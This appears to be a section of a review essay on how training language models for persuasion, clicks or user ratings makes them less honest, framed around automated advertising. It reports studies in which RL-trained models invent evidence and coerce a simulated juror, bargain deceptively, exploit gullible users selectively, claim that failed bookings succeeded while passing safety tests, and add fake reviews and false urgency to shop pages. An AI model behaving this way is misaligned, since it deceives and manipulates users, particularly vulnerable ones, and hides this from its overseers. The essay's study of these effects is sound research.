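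Text feedback trains the writer on simulated comments, which can be unreliable. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) examined pieces of copy that conveyed the same message in different ways. Language models missed the subjective reasons some versions appealed to people, and often justified their choices with generalities such as clarity or "vibe". El and Zou note that the writer may be picking up stylistic cues that the simulated audience likes because they match its own style. Given the results of the human test, this is unlikely to fully explain Llama's gains.

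*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the use of so few personas "a significant limitation". Adding more would only partly fix this, because GPT-4o-mini would still be playing all of them. If it tends to treat specific-sounding claims as true, it will probably do so whether it is playing Dorothy or the washed-up actor.

Choosing between two pitches also differs from responding to an ad. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) points out that ad clicks are rare and that someone interested in a product may still ignore an ad for it. The simulated shoppers had to read both pitches, so they could not reward a claim for catching their eye in a crowded feed. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) notes that language models also tend to favour the first answer when judging pairs. If the order is random, this bias pulls win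 rates toward 50% and hides some of the real difference between the pitches.

These weaknesses bias the results in different directions. A trusting audience that never receives the product would exaggerate the rewards for false claims, while an audience that reads everything would understate the value of a false claim that grabs attention. The mismatch between simulated and real shoppers would shrink if people let AI assistants shop for them. El and Zou argue that a simulated audience would then accurately reflect the market, because the buyer reading the pitch would also be a language model.

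## Reinforcement learning for persuasion and bargaining

El and Zou trained their models only once on winning pitches, while reinforcement learning (RL) repeats the cycle of writing, scoring and training many times. Some of the clearest evidence on how RL affects honesty comes from games in which language models argue criminal cases or haggle over groceries, because researchers know exactly what information the model had.

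### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

Wei and colleagues trained models to win convictions in cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had already split the trial transcripts into separate items of evidence, such as a constable's statement that he found the missing clothes under a bed. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 of these cases and tested on another 100.

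The prosecutor is a small model, either Qwen3-4B or the Qwen3-8B that El and Zou also used. It reads a summary of the case and the list of evidence, then makes three arguments to a larger Qwen model playing the juror. After each argument, the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward is simple:

reward = juror's final probability of guilt − juror's starting probability

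Moving the juror from 10% to 90% earns 0.8, whether or not the arguments are true. Nobody told the prosecutor to lie, and its instructions included the sentence "Be honest about what you present."

The list contains all the evidence the prosecutor has, so a specific fact that appears neither there nor in the case summary must be made up. In an open debate, someone counting false claims would have to investigate each one. Counting unsupported claims in ads relies on the same reasoning, with the product description in place of the list of evidence. Wei and colleagues had another copy of the juror model audit the arguments and count only new, checkable facts, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. It didn't count exaggerations, bad inferences or doubtful cases as fabrications.

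### From one invented fact to six

Before training, Qwen3-4B, playing a prosecutor, raised a "stubborn" juror's belief in guilt from 10% to 59% on average, and Qwen3-8B raised it to 47%. After 100 steps of training, both models raised it to about 96%. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

In one case, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After a first round of mostly real evidence, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and pointed out that there was no confession and no eyewitness to the theft. The trained Qwen3-4B then claimed that a note had been found in one defendant's handwriting: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a public house, which could not have existed because the trial took place no later than 1913.

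Qwen3-4B made up more when the juror was harder to convince. After training against a neutral juror who started at 50%, it fabricated something in 73% of its games. After training against a stubborn juror, it did so in nearly all of them. The stubborn juror was told to demand overwhelming, corroborated proof, which the real evidence often couldn't supply.

The habit carried over to tasks outside the training. One was a house-selling game from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The seller knows five facts about the house, such as whether it has a garage, and tries to get a buyer to come to a viewing. After its training as a prosecutor, Qwen3-8B made more than twice as many fabricated claims in this game as before. This result is the closest to advertising, because a model that learned to invent details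 in ads for phone cases to increase sales might also invent them in ads for mattresses.

The increase probably comes from the reward rather than from further training itself. In later runs, Wei and colleagues trained the same models for twice as long with a penalty for misconduct, and those models had fewer misaligned strategies than the ones trained without the penalty.

The exact number of fabrications is less certain than the direction of the change. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own. None of the 30 games came from the models trained only on the juror's belief, which are the ones with more than six fabrications per game.

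### What moved the juror

Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 42 strategies and labelled 11 of them misaligned because they either distort the facts or coerce the juror. The average number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25% during training. To find out which strategies the reward favoured, they analysed 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror. To add variety, they prompted the prosecutor in some conversations to use only one named strategy. They measured how strongly each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt.

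Three misaligned strategies were among those most strongly associated with larger changes in the juror's belief: misrepresenting a real piece of evidence, inventing evidence, and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what probability to hold. Their use also grew the most during training. But several legitimate strategies were also associated with larger changes in belief, including logical appeal and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point). The prosecutor therefore had honest ways to earn more reward, although the reward did not favor them over the misaligned ones.

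These are correlations, and the order of events could distort them. The prosecutor sees the juror's stated probability between rounds. In one game, a trained Qwen3-8B was shown that the juror was already at 92% and then declared the probability of guilt to be "98% or higher". That counts as belief coercion, but most of the change in belief came before it, so the correlation could overstate coercion's effect. For fabrication, the correlation could understate the effect if models fabricate mainly when a juror resists.

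### Whether the model recognized its own inventions

Wei and colleagues call a model's false claim deception if the model can tell that it is false, and hallucination if it can't. To distinguish the two, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training (the start, step 50 and step 100) and asked the models from each stage whether the claims were true facts about the case. One version of the question gave only the case and the evidence. The other replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with a question the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

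Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, which would make sense if they had become more blatant. But models from later in training were worse at recognizing the same set of claims. Models from every stage made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the trial.

Both explanations therefore seem to apply to some of the claims, but the test is better at identifying hallucination. A model that accepts its own invention as evidence has clearly failed to recognize it as invented, but a model that rejects the claim when asked may still not have checked it while writing. The distinction makes no legal difference for an ad, but it affects the remedy. Asking the model that wrote an ad whether its claims are true could be a simple safeguard, but this experiment suggests that training for persuasion makes it less reliable.

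### Attempts to make the training honest

The simplest remedy was a longer prompt that defined the 31 permitted and 11 forbidden strategies and told the model not to invent evidence. Before any RL, the longer prompt reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Adding clean examples helped more. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 614 conversations in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. The reductions were 19.2% and 27.2% when the examples came from the model itself, and 45.1% and 16.4% when they came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

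These gains faded quickly once RL began to reward the juror's belief, though the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest than untreated models at the same stage. In one game, a model with the longer prompt wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims. It then cited a nonexistent letter dated 1 November 1849 and said it was written a week before an assault that took place on 3 November.

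Changing the reward worked better. The prosecutor lost 0.3 points for each kind of misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a game. After 200 steps, misaligned strategies fell by 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 55.3% for Qwen3-8B. With GPT-5.4-mini's examples as a starting point, they fell by 72.1% and 60.5%.

The penalty reduced how much the models gained in persuasion. With the penalty alone, the change in the juror's belief grew by only 27.3% and 26.0% during training, compared with about 76% and 132% without the penalty and with the ordinary prompt. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's examples recovered some of the difference, with gains of 31.0% and 48.5%, and brought the small models to about the same balance of persuasion and honesty as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. In the case of the sailor's clothes, a model trained this way argued only from the constable's evidence and the fact that the defendants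 had lied to him, and the juror's belief was still at 82% after two rounds.

Most of the improvement came from less coercion, and distortion of the facts was harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty counts kinds of strategy rather than instances, so once a game contains one invented fact, five more don't increase the penalty. An invented fact that moves the juror by more than 0.3 also still produces a net gain. The choice of forbidden strategies matters too. Wei and colleagues class "supply scarcity" and "time pressure" as legitimate. An ad writer trained with the same list would lose points for inventing the number of items in stock, but probably not for a vague warning that an item is selling fast.

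The last remedy was to teach the models to spot fabrications. The training examples included real evidence, paraphrased evidence, evidence with one detail changed, and evidence the models had invented. The models became nearly perfect at identifying inventions, but the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed. The penalty improved conduct without significantly improving detection. A prosecutor that can recognize an invented letter still gets a higher reward for presenting it. Similarly, a good detector in an ad system would help only if its output were used to block ads or calculate the reward.

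Abdulhai and colleagues had earlier added honesty to the reward in the same house-selling game. They scored how far a conversation misled the buyer about the house, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary Llama model scored 0.49, and a model trained with RL that penalized misleading the buyer scored 0.11. Success at the sales task fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations, without RL, lowered the deception score to 0.25 and left success at 0.52. Results varied a lot between conversations, but they suggest that a seller can often remove a good part of the deception with little loss of sales, and that removing more reduces sales.

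### Bargaining over groceries

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies a game with two self-interested sides, unlike the courtroom game, where only the prosecutor is trying to win. A buyer and a seller negotiate the price of an item such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer has a highest acceptable price and the seller a lowest one. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so a deal is possible. In each round, both send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. In some games, only one side knows the other's limit.

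Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RL as the buyer, the seller, or both at once. The reward was the share of the gap that the model captured, or zero if there was no deal. GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side against one's own interest). The untrained models averaged about 2, the score for withholding information without misleading anyone.

Training made both the buyer and the seller better at bargaining and less honest. The figures here are from games in which the trained side knew both limits, as it had during training. The trained buyer moved prices in its favour by about 45% of the gap, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. For the seller, the RL method GRPO raised prices by 35% of the gap and lowered honesty by 0.44, while another method, CISPO, raised prices by 47% and lowered honesty by 0.72. The effects were in the same direction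 for goods costing up to $10,000, although training used only goods under $10.

The fall in the score from 2 to around 1.3 goes beyond withholding information and into what the scale describes as misleading claims. A smaller drop could be harmless. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that untrained models often reveal their own price limit by accident. A negotiator that stops doing this becomes less forthcoming without deceiving anyone.

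The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, did not prevent this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001, and Wei and colleagues used 0.01. Even at 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 could multiply a text's odds by about 22,000 under the earlier formula, so these experiments provide little evidence of what a heavy penalty would do.

The trained side gained mostly at the other side's expense. Against the seller trained with CISPO, the untrained buyer's average share of the gap fell from 63% to −3%, so on average it paid more than its own limit. This could happen only because the buyer bid above that limit, a mistake a careful shopper would avoid. The trained seller also lost business, as the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell by 28 percentage points. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, the result favoured sellers and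 reduced the total value of trading. In one setting, the seller gained 15% of the gap while the buyer lost 22%.

It is much less clear whether dishonesty earned the extra money. With messages switched off, the CISPO seller still got high prices when it made a deal, but it closed only 30% of negotiations instead of 76%. Its messages seem to have helped get the buyer to accept a price that came from aggressive offers. The CISPO buyer lost nearly all its advantage without messages, while the GRPO buyer in the same setting kept all of it.

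The messages were often bland. In one negotiation over a 5 kg bag of salt, the trained seller wrote that it wanted a fair price that benefits both parties, and asked for $7.00 when the buyer's limit was $6.17. The untrained seller used almost the same words but asked for $5.50. GPT-5.2 gave the untrained seller a 2 for honesty and the trained seller a 0. At least part of the fall in honesty scores therefore reflects hard bargaining in friendly language, which in an ad would be closer to puffery than to a false claim about the salt.

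Results for five untrained models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also count against the idea that lying helps in this game. When one side knew both limits, it usually made misleading claims but still got less than half of the gap between the limits. The uninformed side opened with more extreme offers and kept part of the resulting advantage.

The honesty scores are better for comparing models than for judging a single negotiation. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the 16 experiments in almost the same order as GPT-5.2. But on 20 negotiations, most of them chosen because the automated judges disagreed, GPT-5.2 gave exactly the same score as a human rater only 27% of the time.

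### From the games to ads

The prosecutors became far more dishonest than El and Zou's copywriters, whose rate of flagged pitches rose by 20–25%. Repeated training explains some of the difference, but the starting points probably explain more. The untrained prosecutors already invented about one fact per game, which gave the reward plenty of inventions to reinforce, whereas GPT-4o flagged only 1–2% of the untrained copywriters' pitches. An ad writer is more like a prosecutor with a weak case when the product description is sparse, as with the refurbished watch whose features the seller never listed, because it has fewer true selling points to use.

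The juror was also unusually easy to fool. It was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true, and it had no other source to consult. Shoppers get no such assurance, and they can read reviews or look at a competitor's page. They also resist persuasion for reasons a model may not reproduce. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) lists entrenched beliefs, threats to identity and resentment at pressure, and argues that existing simulations largely ignore them. A customer might close the page on an ad that told them how convinced to be, even if a juror model might accept an instruction to raise its probability to 90%. Cheng and colleagues also found a quirk in model jurors, which convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to update by the rules of probability, under which the order shouldn't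 matter.

Ads also provide much less feedback. The prosecutor got a number and the juror's objections after every argument, and could invent exactly what was missing. Someone who scrolls past an ad doesn't explain why, so learning which false claims work would take far more data. A sales chatbot's situation is much closer to the prosecutor's, because customers tell it why they are hesitating. The bargaining results also apply most directly to sales chatbots, since ordinary ads don't haggle. But bluffing about one's lowest price is a normal part of negotiation, unlike lying about the product.

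The problem also seems to occur with real people, not only with gullible simulated users. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. In some conditions, the system generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. The reward model had been trained on how earlier participants changed their minds. Selecting replies this way added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. Across the experiments, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

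The persuasive models made more factual claims of every kind, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, so that finding does not show that people found false claims more convincing than true ones. When prompted to supply information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Accuracy may have suffered because the models ran out of solid facts and kept making claims. A two-line ad has little room for extra claims, but a sales chatbot can keep adding them for as long as the customer keeps talking.

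## Whether optimization singles out vulnerable people

Most of the experiments so far measured how often a model misled people in general. When the content changes with the reader, that average can be low even if the system treats most people well and exploits a few.

Suppose a lender's honest ad has a CTR of 3%, both among readers who are desperate for money and among those who aren't. A second version falsely promises guaranteed approval. The 2% of readers who are desperate click on it 6% of the time, but the rest find it slightly suspicious and click only 2.9% of the time. If everyone has to see the same ad, the false one loses with a CTR of 2.96%, so the other readers' suspicion protects the desperate ones. If the system can show the false ad only to the desperate readers and the honest ad to the rest, the desperate readers lose that protection, because the combination's overall CTR of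 3.06% is higher than the honest ad's.

Such a system's ads would also look fairly honest to an outsider. Every desperate reader would get a false ad, but only 2% of all impressions would be false. A reviewer who checked 100 random impressions would have a 13% chance of finding no false ads.

### A chatbot that learned whom to exploit

The first experimental evidence for this kind of targeting came from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In their therapy setting, users described problems such as gambling, smoking or theft, and the chatbot could read notes about each user's history and character. The notes described 2% of the users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. The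 gullible users gave high ratings when the chatbot supported what they wanted to do, however harmful.

In each round, a language model playing the user rated every conversation from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version. The chatbot learned to encourage gullible users' harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one conversation from the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering taking medication from work to sell. A trained model called the plan "a clever one" and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

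Training only on the most extreme ratings may help explain why so few gullible users were enough. Gullible users take part in about three of every 160 conversations, but if they rate encouragement more highly than other users rate good advice, all three can be among the ten that count as thumbs-up.

The word "gullible" in the notes might have made those users too easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with half the users gullible. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gullible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to exploit the red group even faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to work out the difference as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible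 users and also in 20% of those with the others.

The colour result suggests that withholding sensitive facts from an ad system may not stop it from targeting vulnerable people. A model with no data on who is in debt could still use the time of day or the type of phone, if either is correlated with being in debt and with clicking on false promises.

### Lies about bookings, and the checks that missed them

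Another of Williams and colleagues' chatbots was meant to book flights, hotels, restaurants and events. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that, and they tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often said the booking had gone through. At other times it acted as if it had never tried, or questioned whether the user wanted to make the trip.

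The deception in the booking setting was not targeted, since no user could see that the booking had failed and all of them rewarded the lie. Of the settings, this one is the closest to a false product claim, because users give their rating before they find out the truth.

Williams and colleagues then gave their trained models standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Even models trained entirely on gullible users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were gullible, there was no difference. The test questions gave no sign that the person asking was gullible, so they didn't trigger the behaviour.

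Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the test scores, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was still harmful. The other attempt used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about completed bookings and instead learned a subtler trick, talking users out of booking. The filter had explicit instructions that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it still let through many conversations in which the chatbot hid them.

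In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot trained on the remaining borderline ones and still became consistently harmful. An ad system that removes only the worst false claims from its training data could have the same problem if it doesn't also check the ads it sends out.

### How far the result carries over

The simulated users were highly artificial. Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful advice, and in the main experiment they told the chatbot which ones were gullible. The simulated booking tool also failed every time, which real ones don't. Small choices about simulated users can also change results. In tests of AI assistants, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that asking simulated users to be less polite moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty category.

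Williams and colleagues acknowledge much of this and say they wanted to show that targeting can emerge, not how often it does. For their argument to hold, at least a few real people must reward a system for treating them badly, which is easy to believe. Those people's reactions must also be consistent enough for a model to learn from, which is less certain when people only occasionally press a feedback button.

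A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), found the same targeting in more models, but which models did it depended on the setting. It covered 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, trained in three of the settings. Larger models exploited gullible users less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when a general chatbot advised people on trying something harmful for the first time (+0.81) or flattered their political views (+0.72).

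To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Casting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. Larger models became safer only when the researchers also removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but also better at detecting and exploiting a needy tone. A model writing ads is probably closer to the second situation, since nobody casts it as a therapist or tells it that a reader is easily led.

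The protection in the therapy setting came from safety training, since two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The protection was also hard to predict. Three models in one family started with no measurable difference in how they treated the two groups, but one of them ended up worse than the family's two smallest models.

These experiments support the general finding but don't replicate its most striking part, that it is enough for 2% of users to be exploitable. Half the users here were exploitable, so that claim still rests on Williams and colleagues' work. The training method also differed, comparing several answers to the same user instead of picking the best-rated conversations across all users. Comparing answers this way gives a rare harmful answer less chance of entering the training data.

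### Chatbots trained on real people's reactions

The closest case from a product in wide use is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions to please people.

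The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

As in the simulations, the usual checks missed the problem. OpenAI's offline test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch the update based on the users' reaction.

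In its account, OpenAI doesn't say that the update singled anyone out. At the time, ChatGPT had one default personality for 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the withdrawal. But even uniform flattery does uneven harm, because agreement that is harmless when the subject is a dinner menu may do serious harm to someone in a rage. OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The simulated chatbot used the same kind of information, stored facts about a user, to select whom to exploit.

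Meta has reported a milder version of the same trade-off. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions users could add to its messages. In a live test, the version that gave these reactions the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Han and colleagues warn that optimizing further for the reactions can produce a model that keeps signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

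Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and those messages clustered in areas such as personal writing and bonding with the AI. All the positive examples therefore came from a small and unusual part of the conversations. If lonely people send more hearts than others, a model trained this way will learn mostly from what pleases lonely people.

One way to limit targeting is to get ratings from someone other than the user. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about a paid annotator, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used annotators' preferences as the main reward for its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta did this because users' own signals were noisy, but it should also make exploiting individual users less rewarding. Ad systems trained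 on clicks lack this protection because the person who sees the ad also supplies the click.

### Who sees the bad ads on Facebook

There is direct evidence from real advertising that some groups see more bad ads than others. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) recorded the ads that 132 participants in the United States each saw on their computers over three months, between November 2021 and September 2022. Human raters then sorted 32,587 of the ads into categories. For possible scams and misleading claims, they also looked at the advertiser's website and reviews.

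About 1.8% of the ads were deceptive. A broader group that Ali and colleagues call problematic made up 12% of the ads the average participant saw. Besides deceptive ads, it includes clickbait, ads that Facebook's rules may prohibit, and ads on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. Some of these are harmless. For example, an ad for an ordinary savings account counts as sensitive.

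The deceptive ads reached people unevenly, with 36 participants receiving 80% of the impressions, compared with 60 for the same share of neutral ad impressions. Participants born before 1980 also saw a higher proportion of problematic ads than younger participants did, by 5.1 percentage points. For deceptive ads, the difference was 1.1 points.

Advertisers caused some of this by choosing older audiences. To isolate Facebook's role, Ali and colleagues looked only at ads whose advertisers had left the audience open to all American adults. A gap of 7.7 points remained for problematic ads. Most of it came from clickbait (4.1 points) and financial ads, and the gap for deceptive ads was too small to distinguish from chance. Among these ads, Hispanic participants saw more deceptive ones, by 2.8 points, but the panel had only 16 Hispanic participants.

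Facebook's software probably steered more clickbait towards older people without any advertiser asking for it, but the evidence that it did the same with outright deception is weaker. A likely reason is that older people had responded to clickbait more often, which would help such ads win the auctions to reach them. Ali and colleagues couldn't see advertisers' budgets, and differences in those budgets might explain part of the age gap.

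Age is also a rough stand-in for vulnerability, which can depend on debt, illness or addiction. Ali and colleagues cite research in which weight-loss ads harmed people with a history of eating disorders or unhealthy dieting, both emotionally and physically. They also found that about a quarter of the ads in the category covering weight loss and gambling used lookalike audiences. To create one, the advertiser supplies a list of people and Facebook finds others who resemble them. If a casino supplied a list of its most frequent customers, Facebook might well find more people with a gambling problem, even if neither company was looking for them.

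### Writing a different ad for vulnerable people

The Facebook results are all about who sees an existing ad. A system that also wrote the ad could find a false promise that works on people in debt and show it only to them. Readers who would recognize the promise as false, and might report it, would never see it.

Williams and colleagues showed something similar with a simulated chatbot, but neither the GPT-4o update nor Ali and colleagues' panel is an example of it in deployed advertising. Meta's planned per-viewer ads bring it closer to being technically possible, although an ad assembled from the seller's own product data is less likely to contain an invented promise than one written freely.

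Even if someone found a deployed system writing more manipulative ads for people in debt, optimization might not be the cause. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal. Without any training on sales results, 12 of them used a customer's distress or money worries to pursue it.

Their method could help separate the two explanations. They compared replies to customers whose messages differed in a single sentence, such as whether money was "extremely tight" or "not an issue". Adding two such reader profiles to a before-and-after test of retraining would show whether training on clicks had made the ads more misleading only for the poorer reader. But such an audit could fail if the system relies on a detail that the auditor never thought to vary, as the favourite-colour experiment shows. Recording the ads that real people receive,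 as Ali and colleagues did, would avoid having to guess that detail, but would require a much larger panel to find enough people who saw ads for the same product.

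## What models do when told to sell, without further training

A company that finds false claims in its automated ads may wrongly blame the click data it used for training, when the model would have made the same claims if simply prompted to sell. To measure the effect of training on clicks or sales, researchers need to know what a model writes with only such a prompt.

An instruction to sell can also make it more likely that a misleading ad is among those available for selection. In the earlier example of a system that writes five ads for each product, 2% of the ads were misleading, and about 10% of the batches contained at least one. If a prompt about maximizing sales raised the share of misleading ads to 4%, about 18% of the batches would contain at least one, so nearly twice as many products could end up with a misleading ad selected.

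### A shoe shop built with ChatGPT

Much of the evidence comes from web shops, which contain a lot of advertising copy. For *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues recruited people online to build web pages for a fictitious shoe company using ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o at the time. The company sold well-known brands and its own sneaker, "The Schu". Ten participants made a product page, and ten made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked ChatGPT twice for changes that would sell more of the Schu or bring in more subscribers. The researchers discarded submissions whose prompts mentioned a specific design element, such as a button, or used words like "force", so the design choices came from ChatGPT.

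Dark patterns appeared in 6 of the 20 first versions and in all 20 final versions, which had an average of five each and a maximum of nine. The final pages contained 101 patterns, including 18 discounts, 11 testimonials, 11 limited-time messages and 7 low-stock warnings. In one conversation, ChatGPT suggested messages such as "Only a few left!" to create a fear of missing out.

The company had no stock, customers or earlier prices, so ChatGPT had no basis for any of these claims. A shop that published them unchanged would be using false urgency and fake reviews. Other patterns were much milder. Seventeen used visual prominence, such as a pulsing animation around the Schu, and many people would not object to a shop drawing attention to its own shoe.

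ChatGPT gave no warning or hint in 16 of the 20 conversations. Its only real caution was that a pre-ticked newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions", which is advice about protecting the shop. In another conversation, it told the participant to replace the reviews it had invented with actual feedback "if available".

Most participants didn't catch the problem either. Seventeen were satisfied or very satisfied with their page. When asked directly about its morality, only four raised concerns such as fake reviews. This is a bad sign for ad tools that rely on the advertiser to approve each ad, although people might check more carefully if the shop were their own.

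The sales goal may not explain the whole increase from 6 pages to 20. The final versions had also gone through two more rounds of additions, and Krauß and colleagues had no comparison group with two rounds of requests for some other improvement, such as making the page easier to read.

### The same request with and without a business goal

A larger experiment avoids this problem because the models built each page component in a single step. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, had four models generate 1,080 components of shop pages, such as carts, deal banners and cancellation forms. A third of the prompts stated no goal. Another third added nine business rules, including "Maximize conversion rate", and the rest added seven rules about usability. Designers labelled every component by hand.

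With no stated goal, 52.5% of the items contained at least one dark pattern. The business rules, which included the instruction to sell, raised this to 68.3%, so most of the problem was there without them. The usability rules lowered it to 46.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

These percentages depend on a broad definition of a dark pattern. Of the 1,061 patterns in the experiment, 226 were colour choices, such as a red button meant to create urgency. Another 114 were cases of missing information, often a sign-up form with no privacy policy. A few were more serious, such as a cancellation form whose only option was to pause the membership.

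With the business rules, there were 210 more patterns than the 294 in the items with no stated goal. Of the extra patterns, 175 were "interface interference", which includes colours, prominence and hidden information. Only 31 were "social engineering", which covers urgency and social pressure and is closer to how misleading ads use words. The increase in social engineering, about nine cases per 100 items, is a more useful figure for advertising than the 16-point rise in the headline result.

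The usual explanation for unrequested dark patterns is that models are trained on data from the web, where manipulative designs are common. According to *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model can reproduce such a design as an ordinary convention. Copying alone doesn't explain why social engineering made up only 14% of the patterns in Chen and colleagues' experiment, compared with 91% in an earlier survey of shops designed by people. Part of the difference is probably that the experiment generated parts of pages in isolation, while testimonials and popularity claims tend to appear on whole pages. More than half of the patterns on Krauß and colleagues' final pages were of this kind.

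Chen and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would help, using six types of item and the two models with the highest and lowest rates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Dark patterns appeared in 54.2% of these items when the models were given no goal, 48.6% when they were told to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs, and 38.9% when they were given a list of twelve human values, such as informed consent and privacy. The differences between prompts were not statistically significant overall. All of the improvement under the list of values came from Gemini, which went from 22 of 36 items with dark patterns to 11. DeepSeek had 17 both with no stated goal and with the list.

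### Playing the sales representative

In a very small experiment, *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found that telling a chatbot to act as a seller changed what it said to customers. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered the same invented customers using the same product facts, once as a truthful general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. The sales prompt included instructions to recommend a suitable product, address the customer's objection and propose a next step.

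In five matched cases, the seller always proposed a concrete next step, while the assistant did so twice. The seller also made four offers it had no tools to carry out, such as shipping a cable and holding a venue, while the assistant made two. Each made a clear and correct product choice in three of the five cases.

One of the seller's mistakes could have cost the customer a lot of money. The customer needed an office but might outgrow it after six months, and the seller recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower. The assistant didn't reach a clear decision, which was less helpful but also less harmful.

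Five cases with one answer each can show that these errors happen, but not how often. Tannenbaum also has a commercial interest. His company is associated with Javo, a sales agent trained on commercial conversations, and the paper argues that merchants need this kind of specialist agent instead of a general model with a sales prompt. The unsupported offers are still fairly good evidence, because they can be checked against the model's tool list, which was empty.

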